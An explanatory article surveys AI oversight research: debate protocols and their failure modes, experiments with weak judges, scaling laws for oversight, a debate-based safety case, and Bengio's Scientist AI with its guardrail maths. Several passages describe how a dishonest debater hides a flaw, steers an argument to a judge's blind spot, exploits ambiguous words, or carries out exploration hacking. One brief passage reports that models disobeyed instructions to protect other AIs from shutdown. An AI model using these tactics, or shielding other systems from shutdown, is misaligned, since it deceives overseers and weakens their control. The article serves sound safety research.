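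The obvious precaution is to keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for a final check. But if developers discard each model that fails and train another, the check gradually becomes part of training. Suppose the training method always produces dishonest models, and the detector catches a dishonest model 90% of the time. There is then a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten models will pass.

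Developers would have better grounds for trusting the next model if they found out why the first one failed and changed the training method accordingly. To do that, they need to explain the failure as well as detect it. The explanation may be much harder to get when a system reasons in ways its developers can't follow.

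## Can two systems arguing against each other let a weaker judge find the truth?

When people can't follow a system's reasoning, another system of equal ability might be able to follow it and point out any errors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two such systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The judge only has to settle the point on which the two systems finally disagree, so she doesn't have to know the answer or understand the whole case for it.

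### The rules

A debate has four steps:

1. Both systems see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

Training repeats this many times and reinforces whatever wins. Afterwards, people can use the trained system's answers without holding a debate each time.

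Suppose someone asks two systems where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. This exchange doesn't cover every consideration about the two places, but if both systems always make their strongest available point, it is evidence of how all the other lines of argument would have gone, much as one game between two Go players is evidence of which is better.

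Ordinary training on an evaluator's approval rewards a system for any convincing falsehood the evaluator misses. In a debate, the opposing system earns a reward for pointing the falsehood out. Whether this helps the judge find the truth depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat the claim as something to test in each setting.

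### Twenty halvings

Suppose a city has 1,048,576 water meters, a system reports the total of their readings, and a challenger disputes it. The judge has no time to add up a million numbers, but she can settle the dispute as follows.

The first system must state a total for each half of the meters, and the two totals must add up to its original figure. If the original figure is wrong, at least one of the two totals is wrong too. The challenger picks a half whose total it considers wrong, and the first system splits that half again. After twenty halvings, one meter remains and the judge reads it. She has done twenty additions and read one meter. A billion meters would take only about ten more halvings.

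If the total was right, the first system can answer truthfully at every stage, and the challenger can never find a false reading. If the total was wrong, a challenger that knows the true subtotals can always trace the error to a single meter.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to show how far this can go. They replace the human with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, $H$ can answer only fairly easy questions. With one system supplying evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check. With two systems taking turns, the answer to question $q$ is "yes" if

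$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots \; H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots) = 1.$$

In words, the first debater has an opening statement $x_1$ such that, whatever the opponent says at each turn, the first debater can reply in a way that leads $H$ to rule in its favour. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect play settles every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play.

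The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. In their one experiment, two systems competed to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. Debate needs some evidence that the debaters cannot falsify. For example, they cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

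### When neither side can find the mistake

The challenger in the meter example could add up the readings. Without the subtotals, it would have to guess at every stage which half was wrong, and it would almost certainly miss a single false reading among the million.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates between people, one side could support a false claim with a long argument whose mistake the other side couldn't locate. Suppose a system claims that a pipe coating is safe and supports this with 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent knows from experience with similar compounds that the coating is toxic, but neither side knows which step contains the mistake. If the opponent picks a step at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 95 steps. If each step rests on 100 smaller ones,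 she would have to check 9,500 of those.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because a sound one can look the same as a flawed one. In both cases, one side says the chance of a mistake is too small to matter, the other says there is probably a mistake somewhere, and the step the judge checks turns out to be fine.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that there is no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without information about the factors that no known method can find in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because it looks so unlike an honest argument. But for every physics question they studied,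 including puzzles about icebergs and a ball on a string, their debaters built dishonest arguments that were harder to recognise.

The dishonest debater can use a fairly general strategy. It repeatedly picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Eventually it either ends up defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

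Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose it if it were wrong. The argument must be either short compared with the computation available in training or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believe many important decisions can't be justified this way. For example, an experienced engineer might be justifiably 90% sure from the sound of a pump that it is about to fail, but be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

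### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to prevent the dishonest side from hiding a mistake. In the method proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the system that proposes an answer must write out its entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The challenger names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

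The challenger can now find the flaw by going through all the steps and predicting how a person would judge each one, instead of having to solve an impossible problem. The honest side can provably always win with not much more computation than it takes to carry out the argument, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. For example, a lawyer could check a disputed sentence in a 10,000-sentence contract without reading the rest.

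People's judgements also differ. In one of the paper's examples, a system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study it considers clearly flawed. It also has to estimate the share of people who would agree, say three-quarters. If the challenger objects, the judge asks a sample of people and checks whether the estimate was about right.

This works if the final answer isn't too sensitive to the individual judgements. Suppose that changing the probability of every human judgement by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K\delta$. The number of human judgements needed then grows with $K^2$, so for an argument of a million steps, the method saves work only if $K$ is well below 1,000. Even with $K = 1$, the constants in the published protocol require millions of human judgements to settle one disputed step, although a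 practical version would presumably use far fewer.

The larger drawback is that the full argument has to exist. A system that wrote a program would also have to explain every part of it in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. If a system reaches a conclusion without reasons it can spell out, as the engineer does about the failing pump, it can't defend that conclusion in the debate. The proof also assumes that human judgements are correct on average and that both systems can predict them accurately.

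### Making the doubter give odds

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debates and change what each side must do. A "prover" argues for an answer, and an "estimator" only gives probabilities:

1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true. The prover receives a small starting reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimator agrees with it.
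2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how their truth is related. If these conflict with its earlier figure in the direction the prover stated, the prover gains.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

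Let $\hat p$ be the estimator's earlier probability for the claim. A random draw from its new probabilities gives a verdict $z$, which is 1 if the subclaims make the claim true and 0 if they don't. The prover's reward for the round is

$$w\,a\,(z-\hat p),$$

where $a$ is 1 if the prover called $\hat p$ too low, $-1$ if it called it too high and 0 otherwise. The weight $w$ grows from round to round, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

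The argument for the false claim about the coating has 100 steps and one hidden mistake. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of about zero and each step a probability of 99%, which is consistent if it expects exactly one step to be wrong. The prover has to pick a step and bet on it. If it bets that 99% is too low and human judgement then settles the bet, it has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99, so it breaks even on average. It could do better only if it knew where the mistake was. If nobody can find the flaw, the prover therefore loses, whereas in ordinary debate the doubter would lose.

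But an estimator could cast the same doubt on a sound argument. Suppose all 100 steps are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Giving each step a 99% chance of being true is off by only one percentage point per step, but it is enough to reject the true conclusion. The honest prover therefore needs an argument that can withstand such small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong.

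Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and six out of nine do. The claim fails only if at least two of the six favourable studies are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the expected number of wrong ones is at most $6\varepsilon$, so the probability of two or more is at most $3\varepsilon$. This argument has $\rho = 3$. The 100-step argument fails if any one step is wrong, so it has $\rho = 100$.

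In practice, the method suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence, as in much of science and law. It doesn't suit mathematical proofs, where one bad step invalidates the whole proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to a proof checker such as Lean.

The main theorem compares what honest and dishonest provers can earn. Let $d$ be the depth of the debate:

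- If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is $\rho$-stable, it can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does.
- If a prover is right about a share $c$ of questions, some estimator can hold its average payoff to $c/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$, where $\eta$ is as small as the designers like. A smaller $\eta$ costs the estimator more computation.

A prover therefore loses reward by giving wrong answers. The protocol needs stability only for its guarantee to honest provers. If the only available argument is fragile, the protocol rejects it even when the conclusion is true, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

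Stability also determines how quickly training can work. If each claim in a five-level argument rests on nine subclaims, an opponent that picks subclaims at random needs about $9^5$, or 59,049, debates to find one flaw. With $\rho = 3$, training gets a useful signal after on the order of $3^5$, or 243, debates. But the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about 134 million when $q$ is nine, so arguments must have only a few subclaims at each level.

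These results reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments but don't remove it. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the first version's definition of stability.

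### Experiments with a weaker judge

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped the judge when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Zachary Kenton and colleagues then found smaller benefits in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Much of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text. Such quotes are useful, but the judge of a superhuman system would often see all the evidence and still not understand it.

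Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this harder case with 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it, so neither model had to argue for an answer it considered wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

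They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
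| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. For training, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, since approving a wrong answer teaches a model to give more of them.

The critic helped only if it was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also checked much less themselves once a critic appeared, and treated its opinion as evidence. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

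Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and one independent criticism gave most of the benefit while using fewer resources. The experiment therefore gives no evidence for the long exchanges that the theorems rely on. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train the models to win debates, so their results don't show what happens when a system learns which arguments persuade the judge.

Human judges may respond to debate differently from AI judges, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports. The AI judges had mixed results. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this fall could have been due to chance. The difference between human and AI judges matters because human time is expensive, and Irving and colleagues expected that models trained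 to imitate human judges would decide most debates.

A little evidence supports the central claim that lying is harder. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the advantage its title describes. But it used subjective questions with no known right answers, so it shows an advantage for sincerity, which helps the judge only if the debaters' beliefs are true.

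### How far ahead can the debaters be?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight weakens as the gap in capability grows. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, and gave each an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. They then estimated how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step.

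For a gap of 400 Elo points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate. It was much lower for the other three games, at 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for finding a backdoor hidden in code and 9.4% for a wargame. A 400-point gap is large but far from unlimited. In chess, the stronger player would expect to score about ten points for each one the opponent scores. The success rates fell further when the systems under oversight were stronger.

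Debate did best, but oversight still failed almost half the time, which is too often to certify anything. The figures also depend on the particular games and on extrapolating from them, so they are better evidence that oversight gets harder as the gap between overseer and system grows than of how often it would fail in practice.

The result is compatible with the benefits that Elasky and colleagues found with strong critics. Their critics had no instruction to mislead anyone, so a stronger critic gave the judge better information. In the games, the stronger player used its ability against the overseer.

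### What has to hold besides the game

Even a perfect set of rules would not show that a particular system is safe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, set out what else a developer would need to prove. Their example is a system that does AI research inside a company. One copy answers staff questions and can't run code. Another runs experiments in an isolated data centre for perhaps twelve hours and returns a research paper. The operators then reset the data centre.

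The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The share of errors stays small once people use the system.
4. The setting is one where that many errors can't cause a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues work through the argument only for the copy that runs experiments. The question-answering copy would need a similar argument that also covers the risks that it persuades or blackmails staff, gives misleading advice, or causes people to lose skills by relying on it. Buhl and colleagues do not consider the argument strong with current techniques. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a review of AI safety cases, none of the alignment safety cases it cites, including this sketch, has had formal peer review.

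A debater could undermine its own training by never trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, because training can reinforce only what the system does. For example, it might never use the one objection that exposes a certain kind of falsehood, so that it can keep telling falsehoods of that kind. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody knows how to rule it out reliably. One proposed test is to keep the proposer fixed and train its opponent further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the opponent was probably already using its best arguments.

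More capable systems would be better at this kind of deception, and might also learn to manipulate the training process in other ways. The sketch deals with the second possibility by assuming that the system isn't extremely superhuman, so the sketch's argument doesn't meet the worst-case standard.

As in Friedl and colleagues' work on graded answers, a judge's predictable mistakes do more damage than random ones. Suppose an argument could end at any of 10,000 simple questions, and the judge is right about all of them except one, where she wrongly believes that a certain compound is harmless. A dishonest debater that can steer the argument to that question will win, even though the judge would be right 99.99% of the time on questions picked at random.

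Debate therefore reduces how much the judge has to understand, but it lets the debaters choose which questions she has to answer correctly. Stronger debaters will be better at finding questions she will get wrong. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, but someone has to recognise those questions.

A debater could also exploit ambiguous words, for example by using "safe" to mean "non-toxic" in one part of an argument and "unlikely to leak" in another. A judge who sees only the last small question won't notice the switch. Cross-examination helps because the opponent can question a separate copy of the debater that doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination.

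**Honesty in real use.** A system might debate honestly in training but behave differently once people rely on it. In the sketch, developers therefore keep training the system during use. They continue to run debates on its answers and actions, and regularly retrain it on the results.

This limits the average number of errors, which is enough only when no small group of errors can do serious harm. Suppose each run of the research system involves 1,000 actions and at most one action in 1,000 is bad, so runs average at most one bad action each. If sabotaging a paper takes twenty bad actions, at most one run in twenty can contain that many, however the system distributes them. But every run could be sabotaged within the same limit if sabotage takes only one bad action.

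An oracle that designs drugs or pipe coatings would often be in the second position, because a single answer can cause a disaster. This becomes more common as capability grows, because each answer is more powerful and people have more reason to act on it without a long delay.

The debate game itself is the part of debate that holds up best as systems become more capable. The theorems depend on the honest side's abilities relative to the task or to its opponent, so both debaters can become much stronger as long as the final questions remain easy for the judge. Nothing comparable protects the training process, the judge or the use of the answers. Buhl and colleagues hope to use debate on systems only slightly more capable than people, in settings that tolerate some errors, and to have those systems help with the research needed for stronger ones.

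## Can a system learn to predict without acquiring goals of its own?

Debate still rewards a system for persuading a judge. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who won the 2018 Turing Award, wants to avoid such rewards. In 2025 he and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would only explain and predict, and he founded the non-profit LawZero to build it.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares a predictor without goals of its own to a simulator of the laws of physics, whose predictions wouldn't depend on what anyone hoped for. People can't separate what they understand from what they want, but he thinks a machine could.

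Bengio blames both stages of ordinary training for giving AI systems unintended goals. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that imitating human text passes on human drives such as self-preservation, and that reinforcement learning then rewards whatever gets results. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, would have put most of the blame on reinforcement learning. Bengio replied that models in experiments have disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. It isn't clear how this helps the models, but people protect others like themselves, so the models may have learned the behavior from human text.

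In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of available actions, and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. LawZero wants a highly intelligent system with few available actions and almost no goal-directedness.

### From claims to probabilities

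The design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* has four parts. Here is how they would handle documents about a pipe coating:

1. A contextualization program rewrites each record as something known to be true. "The coating is safe" becomes "the manufacturer's brochure said in 2025 that the coating is safe". Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that somebody has run, and proven statements appear as plain facts.
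2. A neural network, the Predictor, takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$, and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, an estimate of the probability that $y$ is true. Training moves this estimate towards the Bayesian posterior, $P_n(y \mid x)$.
3. A second model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that could account for the records, such as "the coating breaks down in warm water". The Predictor estimates how probable each one is.
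4. A scaffold puts people's questions to the Predictor. Before releasing an answer, it also asks how much the release would increase the risk of harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. This check is the guardrail.

Contextualization turns a claim into evidence, which can be weak or strong. Suppose half of all new coatings are safe. Manufacturers call 95% of safe coatings safe, but also 90% of unsafe ones, so a brochure that calls a coating safe raises the probability of safety only to about 51%, no matter how many copies there are. If a laboratory calls 95% of safe coatings safe but only 10% of unsafe ones, its report that a coating is safe would raise the probability to about 90%.

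The Explainer helps with questions that the Predictor can't answer well in one step. If there is a 30% chance that the coating breaks down in warm water, an 80% chance that it is toxic if it does, and a 5% chance if it doesn't, the overall chance that it is toxic is

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 27.5\%.$$

In practice, the system would sample many such explanations and average the results. People could also read the explanations behind an answer.

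Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer has to assess whether the claim is true. This trains the Predictor to judge facts in subjects such as psychology, where almost every record is a statement someone made. Bengio and colleagues expect explanations based on facts to do best, because a single fact can explain many records. If the coating is toxic, for example, that could explain laboratory results, customers' complaints and a change in the brochure's wording. They describe this expectation as an assumption that needs testing.

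Nobody has published a complete algorithm for contextualization. The paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but not how. Some cases are hard, such as a table of results in a scientific article, which could count as a measurement or as a claim. The proposed rule is to treat most sources as claims. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors wouldn't make much difference. That seems plausible if the errors are random, but if the program treated every manufacturer's test result as a direct measurement, the errors would all be biased in the same direction. The paper also doesn't rule out attacks on the contextualization program.

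The plain facts mostly come from mathematics, computing and science, so the Predictor might not learn to judge facts about people. Wiblin could imagine the method "completely falling apart" on such facts. Bengio answered that the Predictor would then show it was unsure by giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. In his 2025 talk, though, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of the unobserved statements would drift. If they did, the Predictor might confidently answer a different question from the one people had asked.

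### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, developers judge a Predictor only against a fixed set of records and never select it for the effects its answers have, or might have, in the world.

This excludes reinforcement learning and also choosing between Predictors by the accuracy of their published forecasts. Suppose developers publish forecasts from two Predictors for a year and keep the more accurate one. In the earlier bank example, they would keep the one that announces the run, since its forecast scores better than a forecast that keeps depositors calm. The developers would then have selected a Predictor for causing runs, even though nobody trained it to do so.

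The Predictor can still learn about consequences. People can ask it how likely a run would be if they published a forecast of 95%. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the scaffold chooses between them by a rule that people can inspect, such as picking the least harmful. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to questions about the effects of publishing a forecast is still an open problem.

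The results of past forecasts can also enter a later Predictor's training data as ordinary records, but they can't affect the selection of the Predictor that made those forecasts.

The formal definition uses symmetry. Take possible futures that were equally likely under the prior and swap them, leaving the past unchanged. Let $\sigma$ be such a swap, let $\sigma Q$ be the Predictor $Q$ with its answers changed to match, and let $T(Q \to Q')$ be the probability that a training step turns $Q$ into $Q'$. Training is consequence-invariant when

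$$T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = T(Q \to Q').$$

In other words, training must treat the two versions alike, because they differ only in which of several equally likely futures they favour.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk, in which a number starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step. The Predictor forecasts the chance that the number will go up, and any forecast it publishes from 25% to 75% becomes the true chance. The Predictor could therefore steer the number without ever making a false forecast.

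Up and down are equally likely under the prior, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must give mirror-image forecasts on either side of 0. If $b(z)$ is the forecast at position $z$ minus 50%, then $b(-z) = -b(z)$. The table gives the forecasts that would steer the number towards three different targets:

| Target | At −15 | At −5 | At 5 | At 15 | Does the symmetry allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
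| 10 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | No |
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | Yes |
| 10 or −10, whichever is nearer | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% | Yes |

If a Predictor forecasts 75% when the number is at 5, it must forecast 25% when the number is at −5, which would push the number away from 10. The symmetry therefore rules out a Predictor that steers towards 10 wherever the number is. But 0 is its own mirror image, so a Predictor could hold the number there. It could also push the number 10 steps from the start, provided it had no preference about the direction.

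More randomness can give more protection. If the number moves round a ring of 100 positions and a random draw after deployment sets its starting position, all 100 positions are interchangeable, so the Predictor can't favour any of them.

How much this helps with real harms depends on whether those harms have equally likely alternatives. The end of human oversight, for example, has no obvious counterpart. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it. They apply the requirement to the training process, not to the finished Predictor, which will almost certainly make some lopsided errors by accident. They therefore also have to show that those errors are unlikely to add up to something dangerous.

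### When the guardrail withholds an answer

The designers describe a harmful event, $H$, in ordinary language. Let $p_1$ be the Predictor's estimate of the chance of $H$ if the scaffold releases an answer, and $p_0$ the estimate if it withholds the answer. The guardrail calculates the increase in log-odds,

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},$$

and withholds the answer if $\Delta$ is at least some threshold $\alpha$.

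LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction. If the risk without an answer were 0.1%, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds of harm by about 6.06.

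An answer that raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% would add about 0.69, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.7 would allow it. The same 0.69 increase would take a 10% risk to about 18%, so a threshold that looks strict for rare events allows much larger rises in risk for common ones.

Small increases can also add up. If ten answers in turn each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.69, the odds double ten times and the risk rises from 0.1% to about 51%. The guardrail would still let every answer through.

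To handle this, Bengio and colleagues separately assume that a Predictor matching the posterior exactly would keep the total increase below a limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, over the whole period of use. They say developers must check or assume this for each deployment, because it doesn't follow from the limit on each answer.

One possible remedy is to divide a total risk budget among the answers. With a budget of 0.7 split evenly across 1,000 answers, each could add only 0.0007, which would raise a 0.1% risk to 0.10007%. The Predictor would have to estimate risks with extreme precision, and the developers would need to show how the increases combine.

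The guardrail also relies on the assumption that giving no answer is the safe choice. Engineers who ask which valve to close during a flood may be worse off without an answer, so they would need a different rule.

The people who proposed proving that AI systems are safe wanted a mathematical specification of harm. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that writing one is essentially impossible where people and society are involved. If harm is described in ordinary language instead, the Predictor can consider several interpretations of the description, and the guardrail becomes more likely to withhold an answer if one of them makes it look dangerous. Somebody still has to choose the event, and the paper leaves that question open.

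### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Training starts with a random network, which is very unlikely to have coherent goals. If training continued until the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, the result would be safe under the assumption about total risk. The paper's main theorem is about the Predictors between these two points.

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering at all. The theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

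1. Sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior.
2. For each band, find the share of random initial networks in it that are dangerous. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest of these shares.
3. Assume that training never multiplies the dangerous share of any band by more than $C_{\text{bad}}$. After training, the share in every band is then at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$.
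4. Average over the bands. If $\nu_t(B)$ is the chance that the Predictor is in band $B$ after $t$ training steps, and $A$ is the set of dangerous Predictors, then

$$\nu_t(A) = \sum_B \nu_t(A \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}} \sum_B \nu_t(B) = C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The last step works because the chances of being in the different bands add up to 1.

Suppose that at most one in a trillion random networks is dangerous in any band, and that training multiplies this share by at most 1,000. The chance of a dangerous Predictor is then at most

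$$1{,}000 \times 10^{-12} = 10^{-9},$$

or one in a billion. If training could multiply the share by $10^{12}$, the limit would be 1, which is no limit at all.

Training is supposed to make accurate Predictors far more common than they are among random networks. Comparing Predictors within a band, where they have the same loss, keeps this increase from counting towards $C_{\text{bad}}$.

Bengio and colleagues themselves say that the theorem is only algebra given the assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$. The safety case therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that both numbers are small.

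**Why dangerous Predictors might be rare.** The theorem is meant for harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. In one of the paper's examples, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 healthy users might require it to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors would make any one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

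$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

But errors inside a neural network are often related. A Predictor might make all 10,000 errors because of one mistaken belief, for example that a certain style of conversation is harmless. If 1% of Predictors held that belief, 1% would make all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues offer their calculation only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. They also acknowledge that harmful Predictors could stop being rare if harmful errors lay in directions where a network's parameters can change a lot without increasing its loss.

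**Why training might not favour effective agents.** In his 2025 talk, Bengio used Go to show how rare effective agents are. If only one move in 100 is good and a player makes 100 moves, random play has a $10^{-200}$ chance of following a winning strategy. Yet Go programs learn to win because their training rewards winning, so even extreme rarity doesn't stop training from producing effective agents if it rewards them.

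Consequence-invariance is supposed to remove that reward. Training could then favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, if something that affects training, such as the steepness of the loss, happened to be correlated with danger.

The main worry is that predicting well and having goals could be systematically connected. Finding good explanations is a kind of search, and a network that learns to search well might develop a goal-directed part because such a part helps. Training would then favour such networks for their accuracy, even though their effects on the world were never scored. The bands offer some protection, since they limit the comparison to equally accurate Predictors. But if goal-directed networks improved faster, training might still reach them much more often than random sampling would.

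A more detailed version of the theorem separates these effects. Within a band, the dangerous share is at most

$$\exp\left[K + K^{\mu} + \log N - S\right],$$

where $K$ measures how far training can pick out dangerous Predictors by accident, $K^{\mu}$ how far the random starting point favours them, $N$ the number of harmful patterns and $S$ how rare each pattern is. If the first three terms total 150 and $S$ is 1,000, the limit is $e^{-850}$, which is practically zero. If $S$ is only 100, the limit is above 1. Bengio and colleagues expect $S$ to be much larger than the other terms, because a Predictor answers vastly more questions than any harmful plan involves.

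Researchers could test the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by training many small Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would prove much less. Developers would need about 3 billion safe training runs in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a billion produces a dangerous Predictor.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee".

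### Does the system have to reveal everything it knows?

The Predictor might contain knowledge that it doesn't report. Bengio argues that safety doesn't require a full solution to this problem. He sorts the Predictor's answers into true, false and unknown. He expects its confident answers to be reliable if it has enough data and computing power, although it might answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth.

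That could be enough for safety decisions. If engineers use a coating only when the Predictor is confident that the risk is low, an answer of "unknown" may make them reject a useful coating, but it won't lead them to use a poisonous one. The risk is uncertain, so they can ask whether the posterior probability of poisoning is below 0.1%. Whether it is below that threshold has a definite answer, because the prior and the data determine the posterior.

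The argument depends on confident answers being right. Bengio and colleagues prove that, as training continues, the Predictor becomes vanishingly unlikely to be confident when the posterior isn't, for example by giving a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask.

A human simulator could still give a confident wrong answer, because it might have learned that "the coating is safe" means "well-informed people would call the coating safe". Friedl and colleagues say that their impossibility theorem applies to predictors without goals, including human simulators.

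The safety paper gives a basis for replying to Friedl and colleagues, who assume that training may output any system that does equally well on the observed cases. Bengio and colleagues require a loss whose only minimum is the posterior, so in principle training has only one target. If the records fit two meanings of "safe" equally well, the posterior should give weight to both. Suppose each meaning has a probability of one-half, and the coating is 99% likely to be safe in one sense but only 5% likely in the other. An honest answer would then put the probability that the coating is safe at 52%, which is too low for the engineers to use it.

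The dispute is therefore about whether real training would leave the Predictor giving weight to both meanings. Nobody can calculate the posterior for such questions, so developers can check only whether the Predictor fits the records and answers consistently. A network might settle on the human simulator's meaning early in training and give it nearly all the weight. Bengio and colleagues expect the wrong meaning to fail somewhere, because the same words have to make sense across measurements, translations and contradictory claims. They treat this as an assumption and suggest testing it by asking about the same claim in different forms.

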